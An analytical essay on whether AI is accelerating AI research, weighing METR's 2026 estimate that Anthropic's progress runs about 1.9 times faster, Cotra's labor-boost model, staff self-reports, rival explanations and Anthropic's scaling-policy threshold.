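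The slightly slower pace reported in this self-assessment can't by itself explain Naam's finding that the scenario's 80% horizon was over 100 times too long. Suppose the scenario's horizon doubled every two months. By October 2026, 18 months after publication, it would have doubled nine times. At 80% of that pace it would have doubled 7.2 times, and the scenario would be only 3.5 times too high. Most of the gap probably comes from Naam's use of success rates at work, where AI does much worse than on benchmarks. The scenario was roughly right about the speed of progress on tests but greatly overestimated how well that progress would carry over to ordinary tasks.

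Short-term extrapolation also did badly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* says its author completely failed to anticipate Mythos in an article written shortly before. It then calculates that if horizons doubled every month from April 2026, AI would by the end of the year handle tasks that take a person over five years of full-time work. The author thought this unlikely, and he was right, since METR's November estimate was a doubling every 3.6 months.

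Two opposing forecasts for 2027 are still unresolved. Ord expects appreciable slowing from then on, as labs run out of cheap ways to scale up reinforcement learning and inference. If he is right, the cost of the best models' answers should climb faster than their abilities. Pachocki thinks AI could start producing an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics, in which case log-perplexity should fall even faster than it did in 2026.

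## Is AI now speeding up AI research?

In forecasting an avalanche, Pachocki assumes that AI will do more of the research itself. Research acceleration is the factor by which AI speeds up AI research and development. If a lab does in six months what would have taken it a year without AI, the factor is two. Researchers can't observe the same lab working without AI, so they have to infer the factor from trends, staff reports and models of how research works. METR used all three in its investigation of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026.

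### What METR found at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Its team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which adds up to about half a person-year of work. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze the data. Anthropic also shared its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work and its forecasts for a future model, according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes.

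METR's central estimate is that progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. This estimate comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as writing that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

The estimate is less precise than its confidence interval suggests:

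| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval of the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

The interval covers random error within one analysis. The wider range, from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, comes from choices the analysts had to make.

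METR offers two explanations for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, so its real speed-up would be below 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In that case, the rivals' earlier gains were partly inflated, which makes the industry's old pace look faster than it was and the 1.4 figure too low. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

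METR's overall judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, and it compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

### Why METR credits AI

A company can improve faster because it uses more compute, hires more people, has better ideas or gets more help from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Interviews and surveys suggested that AI was roughly doubling the pace. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure substantially uncertain.

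If "80% of the acceleration" means 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, AI's contribution alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. Most of that contribution comes from AI assisting people. METR heard of few contributions that AI made entirely by itself, though it saw signs that these would soon matter more.

The timing is a slight problem for this explanation. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If AI's contribution then grew while the overall pace stayed near 1.9, the other causes must have faded at about the same rate. This could easily happen, for example if Anthropic found a better training method and used up the easy gains from it. Cotra reads the report this way. But the public graph would look much the same if the original cause had continued.

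Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid. So readers can redraw the graph of AECI scores, but they have to rely on METR's judgment about the causes.

As Mowshowitz points out, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes its judgment more credible. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who change their minds after seeing private data probably saw something persuasive. But METR says that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team disagreed to some extent. Another team with the same access might well have reached a different estimate within the range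 from 1.3 to 3.

### Cotra's calculation

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Her argument has three steps.

She starts from effective compute, the product of training compute $C$ and the efficiency of the methods $M$. Growth rates of things that are multiplied together add up:

$$g_E = g_M + g_C$$

AI that helps researchers raises $g_M$ but not $g_C$. To double the total while compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency must therefore grow faster by a factor of

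$$\frac{2(g_M+g_C)-g_C}{g_M} = 2+\frac{g_C}{g_M}$$

The factor is 3 if compute and efficiency used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if compute contributed half as much as efficiency. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable but uses 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Epoch AI's 2024 estimates of growth in compute and efficiency would give about 3.4, but they describe the whole industry, and Anthropic may differ.

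Her next step is that better methods come from experiments as well as from people. She assumes that labor $L$ and the computation available for experiments $K$ matter about equally:

$$g_M \propto L^{1/2}K^{1/2}$$

With $K$ unchanged, doubling the left side requires four times the labor and tripling it requires nine times, which gives her range of 4 to 9. This range depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance, as the following calculation shows by replacing the exponent of ½ on labor with other values.

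| Weight of labor | Labor needed to double algorithmic progress | Labor needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 39 times |

If experiments are the main constraint on AI research, the labor needed to speed it up quickly becomes implausibly large, so it would be hard to believe that AI had doubled the pace of research.

Finally, each discovery makes the next one harder. Suppose a year of progress at the old pace makes new ideas 50% harder to find, and growth in staff and computing used to offset exactly that. If researchers then find ideas twice as fast, new ideas become $1.5^2$, or 2.25, times as hard to find within a year. The usual growth offsets a factor of 1.5, so research input has to rise by another factor of 1.5, which takes 2.25 times the labor. Researchers who needed a fourfold labor boost to double their pace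 would need a ninefold boost a year later to maintain it.

Cotra therefore guesses that the boost at Anthropic is now about tenfold, though she says it could plausibly be much larger or smaller. She means that it's as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passes outside, not that each has a team of ten, which would waste time coordinating.

The calculation is useful mainly because it shows what a person has to believe, and a tenfold boost is a very strong claim. It means that work that once filled a 40-hour week now takes four hours, including reading, thinking, meetings and checking what the AI did. If even a fifth of a researcher's work gets no faster, the boost can't exceed fivefold, however fast AI does the rest. A tenfold boost is also hard to square with the failure rates of OpenAI's agents on its researchers' tasks. The boost may come partly from work nobody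 would have attempted before, in which case time saved is the wrong measure. Otherwise, either labor matters more than Cotra assumes or AI explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

### Do Anthropic's researchers really work 12 times as fast?

Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate "lines up surprisingly well" with what Anthropic's staff report. The Indian Express reports that in interviews and informal Slack polls, people using the most capable internal model said they were on average around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported a gain half as large from Claude Mythos 5.

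METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's two reasons: people put little effort into their answers, and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The agreement with Cotra's estimate is also weaker evidence than it seems, because her model can produce anything from 3 to 39 depending on the weight given to labor.

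People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR (2026) repeated in February that developers' reports of very high speed-ups can be quite unreliable. The developers in its early trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.4. Correcting for an error of that size would lower a reported 12-fold speed-up only to about 8-fold. But the trial doesn't show how large the error becomes when people believe they are many times faster.

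The wording of the question also matters. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said that AI had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. The gap makes sense because AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth the effort before, such as a nicer chart or a fourth version of an experiment, and finishing these quickly adds speed but little value. If Anthropic's researchers were thinking of speed, and the same ratio applied to them, 12 times the speed would mean about 6 to 8 times the value. Infobae describes the polls as about speed, but The Indian Express describes them as about productivity.

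Respondents to the same survey estimated the value gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. By these estimates, the gain is rising steadily, but far more slowly than a doubling within months.

Records of what people produce avoid some of these problems. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that each engineer was merging eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, because line counts don't measure quality.

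Kwa (2026), who works at METR, estimated what the eightfold increase implies about research. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, he found a boost to researchers of more than twofold in every standard economic model he tried. A simple version of this reasoning treats research output as the product of coding and everything else, each raised to a power (its weight) that reflects its importance. Eight times as much code then gives $8^{1/3} = 2$ times the output if coding has a weight of a third, and $8^{1/2} \approx 2.8$ times if it has a weight of a half.

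The assumption about quality may be wrong, however. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the boosts fall to 1.6 and 2. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did. His figure covers only coding agents and predates the newest internal models, so it doesn't contradict a larger boost in October. But the only evidence for most of the gap between 2 and 12 is self-reports.

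### Was Anthropic catching up?

The most interesting rival explanation comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts. The industry's ECI trend became about twice as steep in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but that acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's trend didn't change until late 2025, when it also became about twice as steep. This change is visible even in the ordinary ECI, without any internal models.

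So each lab doubled its pace once, at different times, and the frontier as a whole didn't double twice. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because agents weren't good enough yet. nostalgebraist questions crediting them with Anthropic's acceleration, since it could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

This would explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers, since their combined record already contains OpenAI's earlier acceleration. It also fits METR's admission that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily too, yet on OpenAI's own index its models have improved only slightly faster than the industry's trend since 2024. That would be odd if AI assistance were enough to double the pace at Anthropic.

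The explanation has some problems. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so if reasoning caused the gain, something must have delayed it until that autumn. Catching up should also get harder once a lab reaches the front, as Anthropic now has, because it can learn from rivals only what they already know. But the argument doesn't depend on copying. On nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI kept its steeper trend after 2024 with no one to copy, and Anthropic could do the same.

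The two explanations imply different trends. A better training method would make the trend steeper once and then leave it roughly straight. If better AI keeps making research faster, the trend should keep steepening unless harder problems cancel the benefit. Nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line since the change but admits that the data are sparse and noisy. METR, however, says its estimate may be too low, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have recently increased further.

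### A jump, more money or a flattering index

Part of the measured acceleration may be the one-off jump at Claude Mythos. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph in several ways. The data rule out a jump with no change in slope afterwards, but they fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

If dprkay's version is right, Anthropic is now moving about 1.6 times as fast as it used to, and a forecast based on 1.9 starts too high. dprkay also expects a fairly long delay between a model's arrival and its effect on later models. If so, Mythos came too late to cause much of the steeper slope right after it.

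Higher spending could also have contributed to the acceleration. Todd calculates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, and notes that more revenue pays for more compute. METR found that training compute didn't grow faster, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, but labs also spend money on experiments, data and staff. In Cotra's formula, compute for experiments counts as much as labor, so increasing it fourfold beyond the usual growth would double algorithmic progress without any help from AI. METR considered headcount and several kinds of compute, and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check whether the figures leave room for a smaller effect from spending.

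The AECI could also exaggerate the change because it focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, where progress may have sped up more than it has in general. METR includes this in its list of limitations, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. But METR also says that AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects.

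A slow starting period can greatly inflate the measured acceleration. By dprkay's reading of the graph, the AECI is now rising by about 29 points a year, so a 1.9-fold acceleration implies an earlier pace of about 15. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20 and the period before October 2025 was unusually slow, the acceleration from that normal pace would be only 1.45-fold.

These explanations are compatible with each other and with a real contribution from AI, and some mixture seems more likely than any one alone. The public evidence that Anthropic's pace has increased is much stronger than the evidence that AI's share is 80%.

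### What Anthropic has said about its own pace

Anthropic has a formal reason to estimate its acceleration, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

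Its statements have moved toward that threshold during 2026, and METR has repeatedly found them too weakly supported or too cautious:

- In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR considered nearly uninformative because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.
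- In August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). It had become less confident of this, because its most concrete tests were close to saturation.
- The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, as Mowshowitz reads it. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.
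- In early November, Anthropic stated in the prospectus for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Cotra thinks the doubling in the pace of progress described in Anthropic's policy has already happened, but the case is less clear than she suggests. METR's central estimate is 1.9 times, slightly less than a doubling. It also compares the present with an average earlier rate, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained one. If Anthropic had a faster stretch before AI helped much, its current rate would have to be higher to qualify. But the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects, and the company seems close to expecting one, since its prospectus says "imminently".

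METR had a similar doubt about an earlier date, July 15. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of that date were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed their early-warning threshold.

The August statement and the threshold also use different baselines. Anthropic's August estimate compared its pace with what it would have been at that time without AI, while the threshold compares its pace with what it achieved in the past. If ideas have become harder to find, researchers without AI might now progress at only 80% of the old rate. AI that doubled their speed would then bring the pace to 1.6 times the old rate, so Anthropic would pass a test based on the first comparison and fail one based on the second. Treating these statements as one series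 of numbers would therefore give a misleading picture of how quickly things changed.

In a fairly cautious reply to METR, carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish agreed that AI was making Anthropic's research faster but found the effect hard to quantify. He promised a report within weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and where it stands against the policy. He also stressed METR's finding that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

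### Can the acceleration feed itself?

AI that speeds up research leads to better AI, which could speed up research further. Cotra warns that if this compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) within a year. Whether it compounds depends on whether each advance helps researchers more than it makes the next advance harder.

Suppose that one step of progress multiplies research labor by $a$ and makes the next step $h$ times harder. Keep Cotra's assumption that labor has a weight of ½, and hold computation for experiments constant. Then

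$$\frac{\text{time for the next step}}{\text{time for this step}}=\frac{h}{\sqrt{a}}$$

| Labor multiplied by | Next step harder by | Time for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 times | 25% shorter |
| 3 | 1.5 times | 13% shorter |
| 4 | 2 times | unchanged |
| 3 | 2 times | 15% longer |

In the first row, if one step takes 12 months, the next three take 9, less than 7, and about 5 months. In the last row, progress slows down even though AI triples the amount of research labor at every step. So a large boost to researchers from AI doesn't by itself show that progress will keep accelerating.

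The reports from Anthropic's staff give a rough idea of $a$. The figure they reported doubled in a few months, from about 6 times to about 12. If the reports are accurate, this would have raised the speed of research by a factor of $\sqrt2$, or 41%. If problems became more than 41% harder during the same months, research slowed overall. Nobody has published a measurement of $h$ at Anthropic, and the polls are a poor measure of $a$.

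The formula also assumes that extra labor can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If testing an idea takes two weeks on thousands of chips, researchers who think ten times as fast will mostly add to the queue of untested ideas. They might choose better experiments or design ones that need less computing, but only up to a point. More computing power would relieve the shortage, but it requires money and chips.

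METR looked for limits in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments and data, and found no evidence of one that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible limits changed several times as it received more detailed information. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

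In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads. He projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. But the last tasks left to people may be the hardest to automate, and they may also determine how fast research goes. For example, a lab could automate 95% of its tasks and still spend most of its time waiting for a few people to decide which results to believe.

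The AECI can provide a partial test over the coming year. If the feedback is strong, Anthropic's models should gain well over 29 points. Another gain of about 29 would be harder to interpret. It could mean that a better training method was responsible all along, or that AI's help is growing just fast enough to keep up with harder problems.
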